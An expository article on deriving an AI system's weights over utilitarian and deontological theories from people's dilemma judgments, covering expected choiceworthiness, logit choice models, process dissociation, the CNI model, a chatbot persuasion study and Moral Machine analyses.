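# Inferring weights over moral theories from human moral judgments

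## Moral credences, choice models and the kinds of weight a study can fit

Suppose 60% of people's answers in a study of moral dilemmas fit utilitarianism, and the rest fit a rival theory. Should an AI system that has to make moral choices then be 60% confident that utilitarianism is correct? Researchers have built statistical models that extract such numbers from people's answers, and some propose using these numbers as an AI system's degrees of belief in moral theories. Whether that makes sense depends on what the numbers measure, and studies that report "weights" have estimated rather different things.

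Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one whose consequences do most for well-being, counting everyone's equally. Deontological theories judge actions by rules that set out obligations and prohibitions, so breaking a rule can be wrong even if it leads to a better outcome. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a utilitarian might tell a lie that would save someone's life, while a deontologist committed to the rule against lying might not. Ecoffet and Lehman also point out that many deontological theories treat causing a harm as worse than failing to prevent it, whereas utilitarians often count the two as equally wrong. This difference is central to sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone steers it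 onto another track, where it will kill one.

### Credence and choiceworthiness

Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" for doubt between moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know every relevant fact about the nets and still not know whether she has a duty to buy them, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

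A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Here, credences are degrees of belief that a moral theory is correct, and they sum to 1 across a full set of rival theories. Choiceworthiness is how good or right an action is according to one moral theory; MacAskill and colleagues define it as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Some theories give choiceworthiness as a number, so that one option can be slightly better than a second and much better than a third, while others only rank the options.

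If every theory yields numbers, there is an obvious way to combine them:

W(a) = Σₜ C(t) × Wₜ(a)

Here C(t) is the credence in theory t, Wₜ(a) is the choiceworthiness of action a according to that theory, and the sum runs over all the theories under consideration. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means choosing the action with the highest W(a). *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) explains the parallel with ordinary decisions under risk, with credence in place of probability and choiceworthiness in place of utility.

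Suppose a machine in the trolley case has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a strict deontological theory that forbids killing. Steering scores 4 under utilitarianism, for the net number of lives saved, and −10 under the deontological theory. Staying on course scores 0 under both. The expected score of steering is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.6, so the machine stays on course even though it considers utilitarianism more likely to be correct than not. With these scores, it would steer only if its credence in utilitarianism were above 10/14, or about 0.71.

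Replacing the −10 with −5 raises the sum for steering to 0.4, so the machine steers. The formula needs a rate of exchange between lives saved and prohibitions broken, but neither theory supplies one that would settle which number is right. Ecoffet and Lehman note that a theory measured in "micro-utils" would get undue influence over one measured in "utils" because its numbers are bigger. For this reason, MacAskill and Ord's article *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends the rule only where all the theories give meaningful differences between options and those differences can be compared across theories.

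Extreme scores make the problem worse. If steering scores −1000 under the deontological theory, a machine with a credence of 0.01 in that theory gets a weighted score of 0.99 × 4 − 10 = −6.04 and does not steer. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory in which the decision-maker has almost no confidence determines the decision.

### Bogosian's proposal for morally uncertain machines

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian argued that engineers should apply this framework to AI systems and design machines to be uncertain about morality from the start. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, report two of his reasons. The first is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and can lead to ideological fights among them. The second is that, with so many competing moral positions, a machine built on any one of them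 will probably be built on a wrong one.

His procedure, as Takeshita and colleagues lay it out, is more elaborate than the formula above, because it has to handle theories that don't share a unit:

1. Merge the theories whose numbers are comparable. The merged theory's credence is the sum of theirs, and its scores are the credence-weighted averages of theirs.
2. Turn mere rankings into scores. Each option gets the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, so a strict ranking of three options becomes 2, 0 and −2.
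3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, so that no theory gains influence just by using large numbers.
4. Multiply by the credences, add up, and choose the option with the highest total.

The division changes the decision in the trolley case. The standard deviation of 4 and 0 is 2, and that of −10 and 0 is 5, so steering now scores 2 on utilitarianism and −2 on the deontological theory. The total is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, and the machine steers. It would also steer if the −10 were −1000, since −1000 also becomes −2. When two theories disagree about two options and the spread is taken over those two options alone, the machine always follows whichever theory has the higher credence. Bogosian wanted to take the spread over a broad, representative set of actions, so that a choice could count as minor for one theory and grave for another.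 Takeshita and colleagues thought such a set too hard to pick and used only the options at hand. Either way, the procedure reduces the influence of the scores' size, so the decision depends a good deal on the credences.

MacAskill and colleagues argue briefly that people ought to be at least reasonably unsure of their moral views, but otherwise set aside the question of which credences anyone should have. They also leave open whether their theory applies to the credences people actually hold or to the ones people ought to hold. That is reasonable for philosophers who study how to act on given credences, but an engineer has to decide where a machine's credences should come from.

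Bogosian suggested several sources for the credences, including the rate at which professional philosophers endorse each theory. Takeshita and colleagues used this idea to combine three language models, each trained on examples meant to represent one theory. They cite a survey of philosophers in which 32% favoured consequentialism (the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs), 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they display. They called these shares roughly equal and set every C(t) to 1. These values are not strictly credences, since they sum to 3, but equal weights of any size rank the options in the same way. Ecoffet and Lehman, who built the framework into agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, mention the system designer's own beliefs or a survey of the relevant stakeholders as possible sources.

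Anyone who disagrees with the designer about moral theories may well disagree about the credences too, then about how to choose the credences, and so on. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, who edited the journal issue in which the proposal appeared, report in *Minds and Machines Special Edition* that Bogosian replied to this objection by saying that some errors will occur but there is no alternative. They point out that one alternative is to keep a human involved in the decisions. They also doubt the proposal's assumption that there is one correct moral theory and each existing theory has some probability of being it, since many moral philosophers would reject that assumption. And they suspect that a procedure for choosing between theories may belong to politics, where the task is to adjudicate between the people who advocate them.

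That suspicion seems justified for any credence taken from a survey. A figure of 32% could be evidence about how likely consequentialism is to be correct, or it could be only the share of respondents who favour it, and the calculation is the same either way. The same doubt applies to another candidate for C(t), the fitted weight, which is any number estimated from people's choices that measures how much a moral consideration, strategy or group counts. Participants say what they would do in a series of dilemmas, without having to name a favourite theory, and a statistical model estimates the weights from their answers.

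### The logit rule and maximum likelihood

The models mostly come from discrete choice analysis, a branch of econometrics that studies choices from a limited set of options. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) explains the field's central idea, that a choice is a signal of a hidden value. Nobody can observe how much a person values steering the trolley, but their choices give evidence of it.

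The signal is noisy. People are somewhat inconsistent, they differ from one another, and the researcher never records everything that influenced them. A logit choice model allows for this by making the better option likelier without making it certain. If V(a) is the value of option a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(V(a)) / Σ exp(V(b))

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all the available options b, including a itself. With two options, only the difference between their values matters. A difference of 0 gives each a probability of one half. If steering has a value 1 higher than staying, the probability of steering is about 0.73, and if the difference is 2, it is about 0.88.

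A researcher can use the rule to infer values from choices by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. Say 100 people each answer the trolley case once, and 60 steer. If the two options had equal value, each answer would have a probability of one half, and a 60–40 split would be possible but somewhat unlikely. If steering were worth 1 more, the rule would predict about 73 steerers, which is too many. The best fit is a difference of about 0.41, which gives steering a predicted probability of 0.6. The observed answers are about seven times as probable under that difference as under a difference of 0, and more than fifty times as probable as under a difference of 1.

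The model converts the 60% from the opening question into 0.41. This number has no natural unit, because the logit formula fixes the amount of noise in advance and estimates are measured relative to that noise. If people answered more consistently, the number would be larger even if they cared no more about the five lives.

### Coefficients, mixing probabilities and population shares

What a study reports as a weight depends on the structure of the model around this rule, and three kinds of weight recur.

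A coefficient is a fitted weight on one feature inside a single value function. Suppose the value of an option falls by β for each death and by a further κ if the option means steering the trolley into someone. In the original case, steering saves four lives on balance, so the difference in value is 4β − κ. Since 60% of people steer, this difference is 0.41. Estimating both β and κ requires a second dilemma. Suppose that only two people are on the main track and that 30% of people steer. Then β − κ = −0.85, which gives β of about 0.42 and κ of about 1.26, so the penalty for steering counts for as much as three extra deaths. These coefficients describe how one person, or one averaged population, trades off considerations within a single judgment. They needn't lie between 0 and 1 or have any particular sum, and nothing in the model corresponds to doubt about which theory is correct, so β and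 κ shouldn't be read as the weights of utilitarianism and deontology.

A mixing probability is the estimated chance that a judgment came from one strategy rather than another. If people who minimise deaths always steer, and people who follow a rule against killing never do, then 60 steering answers out of 100 give a mixing probability of 0.6 for minimising deaths. In this model, people use a single strategy for each judgment rather than weighing deaths against the rule against killing, and the same person may use a different strategy in the next dilemma.

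A population share is the estimated fraction of people whose choices follow one pattern of preferences. Researchers usually get it from a latent class model, a choice model that sorts people into a few unobserved groups, each with its own coefficients, and estimates the size of each group. If 60 people steer in all of ten similar dilemmas and 40 never steer, the share of steerers is 0.6. If a hundred people each steer in six of the ten, the overall percentage is the same, but there are no longer two groups, and the 0.6 describes variation within each person. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases if they collect only one answer from each participant.

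Mixing probabilities and population shares resemble credences much more than coefficients do, but the three are probabilities of different things. Like credences, they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and in a latent class model the shares multiply the groups' predictions much as C(t) multiplies the theories' scores. Martinho and colleagues build on this similarity by using population shares in place of C(t) in an application to transport policy. However, a population share of 0.6 is the probability that a randomly drawn person belongs to a certain group, and a mixing probability of 0.6 is the probability that a judgment came from a certain strategy. A credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism is confidence in a claim about morality, which could be false even if everybody accepted it.

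Neither number has to match the credences of the people in the study. Suppose a hundred participants each have a credence of 0.51 in utilitarianism and 0.49 in the strict deontological theory, and all use the normalised formula on the trolley case. They all steer, so the share of answers that fit utilitarianism is 100%, even though every participant is close to undecided. If the participants were instead sixty convinced utilitarians and forty convinced deontologists, the share would be 60%, but no participant would have a credence near 0.6.

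The literature uses "credence" both for a degree of belief and for a share of a group. Ecoffet and Lehman define it as the degree of belief that an agent or its designer has in a theory, but later suggest thinking of it as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours the theory. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, treat credences as a proxy for the proportion of a group that endorses each theory, though they allow that credences may also represent one person's confidence. They then argue that these proportions should be adjusted to circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot must choose between saving an unconscious patient and saving a store of insulin that might save many diabetics later. With little time and computing power, the robot can't reliably predict whether the insulin will be needed. They argue that the deontological rule to help the person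 in immediate danger should therefore take precedence, even if most people prefer utilitarianism. The weight on utilitarianism falls although nobody has changed their mind about it, so the adjusted weight is hard to interpret as the proportion of people who endorse the theory.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, offers a way to keep the two uses apart. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, a machine with no other information can treat their disagreement as evidence and assign a probability of 0.5 to its being open. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact for their preferences to be evidence of, so the machine needs a fair compromise. Robinson argues that it isn't obvious which treatment is right for moral disagreement. If it is treated as evidence, a fitted weight could inform a credence, but only if there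 is some reason to think that people's answers in dilemmas track which theory is correct. If it calls for a compromise, a fitted weight of 0.6 can go into the formula as a share of influence, without the machine needing a credence of 0.6 in anything.

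## Separate utilitarian and deontological scores from laboratory dilemmas

Most psychological research on sacrificial dilemmas records a single answer per case. In the footbridge case, for example, the only way to stop a trolley from killing five people is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Researchers call a participant's answer utilitarian if they find the push acceptable and deontological if they don't. If 60% of one group and 40% of another find it acceptable, the first group looks more utilitarian, which could be because its members care more about the five lives or because they mind killing less. The percentages can't distinguish these explanations. The two-coefficient model of the trolley case had the same problem, since a single dilemma determined only the difference 4β − κ.

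Psychopathy is the standard example. Many studies have found that people who score high on it are more willing to accept the sacrifice, yet hardly anyone thinks they are unusually devoted to the general good. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) lists three things that could explain such a difference: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Two models are meant to separate these by comparing answers across several types of dilemma.

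### Process dissociation

*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) introduced the older and simpler model, which uses two types of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful action has the better outcome overall, so it is right under utilitarianism but wrong under deontology. In a congruent dilemma, a similar action has the worse outcome, so it is wrong under both. For example, in a congruent version of the footbridge case, pushing someone off the bridge might only save an empty trolley from damage.

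The model assumes that outcomes decide a judgment with probability U. If they don't, the participant rejects the action because it is harmful with probability D. If neither consideration decides the matter, the participant accepts the action. This gives two equations:

P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

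U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)

D = P(reject, incongruent) / (1 − U)

A participant who rejects 80% of the congruent actions and 50% of the incongruent ones has U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and D = 0.50/0.70 = 0.71. The model doesn't require these scores to sum to 1, though here they nearly do. Rejection rates of 95% and 50% give U = 0.45 and D = 0.91, which sum to 1.36, while rates of 40% and 30% give U = 0.10 and D = 0.33, which sum to 0.43.

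The scores needn't sum to 1 because D applies only to the judgments that outcomes have not already determined, which are 70% of judgments in the first example. The mixing probabilities are therefore 0.30 for outcomes, 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.50 for the rejection of harm, and 0.20 for neither. Anyone deriving credences from process dissociation would have to start from these three numbers and decide how to treat the 20% of judgments attributed to neither theory.

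The two scores also depend on which consideration is assumed to come first. If rejection of harm comes first and outcomes matter only when it doesn't determine the answer, the same responses give D = 0.50 and U = 0.60, so the participant now looks more utilitarian than deontological. The mixing probabilities stay at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Conway and Gawronski put outcomes first to match Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which people have an automatic reaction against causing harm and slower reasoning about outcomes sometimes overrides it.

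The main evidence that U and D measure different things is that experimenters can change one without changing the other. Conway and Gawronski found that giving participants a mentally demanding task lowered U and left D unchanged, while a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised D and did not affect U. The percentage of utilitarian answers would have fallen in both experiments.

These scores can't separate a principle against harming from a general dislike of intervening, because the deontological answer to both types of dilemma is to do nothing. Someone who says no to every proposed action gets U = 0 and D = 1, the scores of a perfect deontologist, whichever motive they have.

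### The CNI model

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by adding dilemmas in which a norm requires action. Its CNI model has three parameters. With probability C, the participant does whatever has the better consequences. Otherwise, the participant follows the relevant norm with probability N. If neither consequences nor the norm determines the response, the participant does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I, regardless of the dilemma. An I above 0.5 therefore means a general preference for inaction, and an I below 0.5 means a general preference for action.

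One of their scenarios concerns a police officer and a suspect under interrogation. In the table, n stands for (1 − C) × N, the chance that a participant follows the norm, and r for (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I), the chance that a participant acts out of a general preference for action. The last column gives the share of participants in the first of the 2017 studies who chose to act.

| Proposed action | Norm | Better consequences | Predicted chance of acting | Observed |
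|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture a suspected kidnapper of children | Forbids it | Acting | C + r | 65.7% |
| Torture a suspected thief of paintings | Forbids it | Not acting | r | 16.4% |
| Report a partner who is torturing the suspected thief | Requires it | Acting | C + n + r | 68.2% |
| Report a partner who is torturing the suspected kidnapper | Requires it | Not acting | n + r | 44.3% |

Setting I to 0 means that anyone whom neither consideration moves will act, and the first two rows then reduce to process dissociation. The full model has three unknowns and four rates to fit, so it can fail to fit them. The battery has 24 dilemmas, made up of six scenarios in four versions each. That is too few to fit the model reliably to one person, so the 2017 estimates are for groups, fitted by maximum likelihood to all their members' answers.

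Gawronski and colleagues give the estimates for all eight studies, each with just under or just over 200 participants:

| Comparison | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men → women (1a) | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.56 |
| Men → women (1b) | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.26 → 0.40 | 0.46 → 0.53 |
| Low → high mental load (2a) | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Low → high mental load (2b) | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.28 → 0.27 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
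| "Is it acceptable?" → "Would you do it?" (3a) | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.39 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.61 |
| "Is it acceptable?" → "Would you do it?" (3b) | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
| Low → high psychopathy (4a) | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.53 |
| Low → high psychopathy (4b) | 0.27 → 0.13 | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.53 |

Men and women differ most clearly in N. Mental load raised I and had no significant effect on C, which suggests that the drop in U under load in the earlier work was at least partly a growing reluctance to act. Asking participants whether they would perform an action, rather than whether it is acceptable, raised I by 0.13 or 0.14. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that thinking about the reasons for one's choices increased sensitivity to norms and had no effect on C or I, which fits poorly with the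 idea that reflection favours utilitarianism.

The last row explains much of the psychopathy puzzle. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, the predicted chance of acting is C + r, which is 0.27 + 0.19 = 0.46 for the low-psychopathy group and 0.13 + 0.41 = 0.54 for the high-psychopathy group. The high-psychopathy group would accept the sacrifice more often, even though it is about half as sensitive to consequences, because norms have less effect on its choices.

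The model attributes many judgments to neither consequences nor norms, though this is less often noted. The chance that neither decides a judgment is (1 − C) × (1 − N), which ranges from 46% for the women in Study 1b to 87% for the high-psychopathy group in Study 4b. For the men in Study 1a, consequences account for 19% of judgments, norms for 12% and neither for the remaining 69%. These would be odd credences for a machine to have, because most of the weight would go to neither theory.

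### Baron and Goodwin's criticisms

Researchers have long disputed what that remainder consists of. In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) argue that a bias against action is one reason people reject utilitarian options, so it makes no sense to treat it as a rival to deontology. "First, do no harm" is a familiar deontological rule, and following it in these dilemmas would tend to lead to inaction. Gawronski and colleagues largely accepted this. They replied that the I parameter could reflect such a norm but is still worth separating from N, because the two lead to different answers when a norm requires action. Asking participants what they would do raised one parameter and lowered the other.

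Among the women in Study 1a, norms determine about 26% of judgments, and a general preference for inaction produces another 29%. The weight on deontology is therefore about 0.26 if deontology includes only following norms, or 0.55 if it also includes the preference for inaction. The data can't determine which definition is right.

Baron and Goodwin also doubt that researchers can reverse a norm without changing its strength. In the transplant scenario, a surgeon can kill a patient for his organs or, in the reversed version, stop another surgeon from doing so. The duty to intervene is surely weaker than the duty not to kill, and intervening has its own side effects, such as undermining a colleague's authority. Gawronski and colleagues agree that prohibitions are usually stronger, but regard this as a finding that the balance between N and I can capture.

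However, the model assumes that I is the same in all four versions, and the torture scenario fits this assumption poorly. According to the model, switching the consequences should change the rate of action by C whether the norm forbids or requires acting. In Study 1a, the change was 49 percentage points when the norm forbade acting and 24 when it required acting. The fit is much better when all six scenarios are pooled, and the model failed a standard test of fit only twice across the authors' 23 published studies with this battery.

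Baron and Goodwin also criticise how the CNI model treats answers that go against both the norm and the consequences, which they call perverse. The model attributes these answers to a preference for action or inaction. In Study 1a, 29% of answers were perverse where both considerations opposed acting, and 32% where both favoured it. Baron and Goodwin suspected that many participants saw the cases differently from the experimenters, so they asked 100 people which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. For two scenarios from the battery, 26% to 40% of answers were perverse by the experimenters' classification, but only 4% to 9% by the participants' own. In a scenario about a ransom for a journalist, some objected that one should never pay ransoms. Carelessness also contributed, since people who answered faster gave more perverse answers.

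In a second experiment, participants tended to think that the rule and the better outcome favoured the same option, even in dilemmas designed to make them conflict. Baron and Goodwin suggest that people adjust one judgment to fit the other to remove the conflict. If so, a utilitarian answer need not come from weighing a rule against consequences, or from choosing between the two.

Gawronski and colleagues answered that their model describes patterns of behaviour, not conscious thought. They argued that participants need only respond as if they shared the experimenters' view of the norms, and N was above zero in every study, except in the high-psychopathy group of Study 4b. But they found that the ransom scenario was faulty, because the norm had no effect on responses in six of the eight studies and the reverse of the intended effect in the other two. Excluding that scenario left the statistical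 significance of 23 of the 24 comparisons between groups unchanged.

This is a good defence of the comparisons, but a weaker one of the values themselves. Dropping one scenario out of six raised N from 0.15 to 0.23 for the men in Study 1a, and from 0.36 to 0.45 for the low-psychopathy group in 4b. Such shifts are acceptable to a psychologist comparing two groups, but an engineer who wants to give a machine the right weight on norms needs some reason to prefer one set of scenarios.

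Reversing the order of C and N has a similar effect. It left 21 of the 24 verdicts unchanged and reversed the direction of none, but it can change the estimates. For the women in Study 1a, the original order gives C = 0.22 and N = 0.33, while the reversed order gives C = 0.29 and N = 0.25. As in process dissociation, the second parameter is a conditional probability. The mixing probabilities are the same under both orders apart from rounding, which is another reason to use them when the size of a weight matters.

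Baron and Goodwin (2021), in a response also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, concede that the model fits the data well and that the order has made little difference so far. But a model can fit well and still misestimate its parameters if most of the scenarios are ambiguous in the same way. They imagine a health provider choosing between a screening test for all its members, which would save 1,000 lives, and one for a randomly chosen half of them, which would save 1,100. In their example, half the participants choose equality, half choose to save more lives, and nobody gives a perverse answer. The model then estimates C at 0.5 and N at 1, and it can't estimate I. So the CNI model needs a fair number of perverse answers to work, and clearer dilemmas produce fewer of them.

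Both sides have a point, and the disagreement continues. Gawronski and Ng's *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews the findings obtained with the model and the criticisms of it. In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) build a new model on it to study how individuals differ when moral views conflict. They also use an argumentative task to find out what participants think on reflection. This seems a sensible direction, because participants and experimenters often disagreed about which norm was at stake.

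### Willingness to sacrifice and impartial concern

C might not deserve the name "utilitarian" even if it were measured perfectly. Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues argued in 2015 that willingness to sacrifice one person for several does not reflect impartial concern for the greater good. Utilitarianism requires people to count a stranger's welfare as much as their own, and the footbridge case doesn't test whether they do. A person might give most of her income to strangers abroad but never be willing to harm one person to help others. If she rejects every action in a process dissociation study, her U is 0.

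In 2018 Kahane, Everett and colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures impartial beneficence and instrumental harm separately. Participants rate their agreement with nine statements. Five are about impartial beneficence, such as whether a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life. The other four are about instrumental harm, such as whether it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others. People high in psychopathy tended to score higher on instrumental harm and lower on impartial beneficence, while people with more empathic concern showed the opposite pattern. A single utilitarian score would hide these differences.

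Paul Conway and colleagues replied in 2018, using process dissociation and the judgments of philosophers, that sacrificial judgments do reflect concern for the greater good. The CNI results on psychopathy support this, since the high-psychopathy groups were no more sensitive to consequences than others. But this answers only part of the objection, because participants in the CNI scenarios decide what happens to other people, as surgeons, police officers or hospital directors, and don't have to say how much they themselves would give up. At best, U and C are weights on one component of utilitarianism, the one that conflicts most sharply with prohibitions on harm.

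### Conversations with morally programmed language models

Process dissociation scores are also fairly easy to change. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used two chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one instructed to reason from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. In their first experiment, 124 people answered ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a randomly assigned chatbot before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they answered the dilemmas alone again.

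The scores that the authors report can be negative, so they are evidently standardised and don't have the 0-to-1 scale of U and D.

| Chatbot and score | Before | During the session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological chatbot, deontological score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological chatbot, utilitarian score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian chatbot, deontological score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
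| Utilitarian chatbot, utilitarian score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and had no significant effect on the other. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological scores and 0.98 in utilitarian scores during the session, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. These are large effects for a single session. Only the deontological score fell significantly afterwards, so Lyu and colleagues conclude that the utilitarian shift lasts better. But the two declines, 0.23 and 0.16, differ too little to be strong evidence for that.

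A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that answered without a chatbot. Compared with this group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations and, unlike in the first experiment, lowered utilitarian scores by 0.75. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 and barely changed deontological scores.

Participants then rated eleven proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination and the death penalty. By raising participants' deontological scores, the deontological chatbot is estimated to have reduced their intention to vote for each of the eleven policies and their agreement with ten of them, by up to about half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect through the moral scores. The evidence that the scores affect policy views is weaker than the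 evidence that the chatbots affect the scores, because the experimenters assigned the chatbots but not the scores.

Lyu and colleagues may be overstating the two-week result when they take it as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. The follow-up used the same twenty dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot, so they may have remembered their conclusions about those cases without changing their general outlook. Everyone in the first experiment used a chatbot, so it can't show how far scores would have drifted over three weeks without one. The control group in the second experiment shows that the immediate effect is real, but that experiment had no follow-up.

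Even a temporary shift is a problem when a machine's moral weights come from people's answers. If those people have recently discussed similar dilemmas with a chatbot, the weights will partly reflect principles the chatbot's developers chose, and a new system using those weights would inherit the principles as though they were the public's own.

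## Utilitarian, deontological and hybrid models of Moral Machine choices

The Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, collected about 40 million answers, compared with a few thousand in each study of the CNI model. These are enough to estimate a separate coefficient for every kind of victim and to check whether a model built from utilitarian and deontological parts leaves anything out.

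### The Moral Machine experiment

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made in an online game between June 2016 and December 2017 by 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the player decides whether the car should stay on course or swerve. Either choice kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. The twenty kinds of character include babies in strollers, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

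A session has thirteen dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit people against large people, and high status against low status. The game also randomises which group is in the car's path, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

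Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities, averaged over everything else that varied. For age the difference is 0.49, so players spared the young in roughly three out of four dilemmas between young and old. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans, more characters and the young. The preference for sparing people crossing legally was moderate, and the preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

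Simple one-against-one dilemmas give a better idea of the sizes. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) tabulates several of them from the same data. The figures below are the percentages of players who saved the first character in dilemmas without a crossing signal.

| First character against second | Car heading for the first | Car heading for the second |
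|---|---|---|
| Boy against old man | 83% | 93% |
| Man against dog | 79% | 83% |
| Criminal against dog | 44% | 52% |
| Woman against man | 51% | 81% |
| Male athlete against large man | 45% | 82% |

These average preferences varied somewhat between countries, which Awad and colleagues grouped into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in a "Southern" cluster of mostly Latin American countries. Differences between demographic groups were smaller. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious players all leaned the same way on all nine preferences. Other researchers have since used the data to combine respondents' preferences into one group decision and to compare language models with people.

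### Three value functions

The average effects of age and legal crossing are not enough to predict what players do when a child crosses illegally. Agrawal and colleagues therefore fitted logit choice models, which assign a value to each side of the road and can predict choices for any combination of features. They used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

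Their utilitarian model adds up the characters:

V(side) = Σᵢ uᵢ × nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side, and uᵢ is the coefficient for that type. Nothing forces the twenty coefficients to be equal. The deontological model ignores who the characters are and looks only at principles:

V(side) = Σₘ λₘ × fₘ

The variable fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to that side and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is the strength of the principle. There are two. A side loses value if saving it requires the car to swerve, and it loses value if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The second penalty reflects the idea that people who break the law give up some of their right to protection. The hybrid model adds the two sums:

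V(side) = Σᵢ uᵢ × nᵢ + Σₘ λₘ × fₘ

All three models use the logit rule to turn these values into choice probabilities. The hybrid has 22 coefficients, estimated by maximum likelihood from all respondents' pooled answers.

Suppose the car is heading for an old woman who is crossing illegally, and the only way to save her is to swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. The coefficients for this example come from a close relative of the hybrid. Agrawal and colleagues built it by starting with the hybrid's features and all their two-way and three-way interactions, then discarding every term whose coefficient might plausibly be zero. None of the interactions that remained applies here. The old woman is worth 0.365 and the cat 0, crossing illegally costs 0.950, and swerving costs 0.274:

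V(woman) = 0.365 − 0.950 − 0.274 = −0.859

V(cat) = 0

P(save the woman) = exp(−0.859) / (exp(−0.859) + exp(0)) = 0.30

If only the characters counted, the prediction would be 59%. The two penalties lower it to 30%. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier version of the work, reports that its hybrid predicted 31% for this dilemma and that 67% of players saved the woman.

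### Fit and sample size

Agrawal and colleagues fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. They also trained a neural network on the same information, with no theory about how the features combine. Accuracy is the share of choices that a model predicts correctly. AUC compares every case where the player saved the left side with every case where the player didn't. It is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the first case a higher probability of saving the left side, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AIC measures misfit and adds a penalty for each coefficient, so lower is better. It is reported per choice here, and tossing a coin would score about 1.39.

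| Model | AIC | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | – | 0.890 | 80.4% |
| Neural network | 0.999 | 0.833 | 76.8% |
| Hybrid | 1.052 | 0.814 | 75.6% |
| Utilitarian | 1.161 | 0.779 | 71.9% |
| Deontological | 1.303 | 0.631 | 63.0% |

The upper bound comes from predicting, for each dilemma, the choice most players made. It falls well short of 1 because players disagree about the same dilemma, and no model given only the dilemma can predict both choices correctly.

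These accuracies should not be converted into weights on the two theories, because the utilitarian model has twenty coefficients while the deontological model has two, and because each part's contribution depends on which is added first. The two penalties alone raise accuracy 13 points above a coin toss, but they add less than 4 points to a model that already includes the characters. The sizes of U and D in process dissociation had the same problem.

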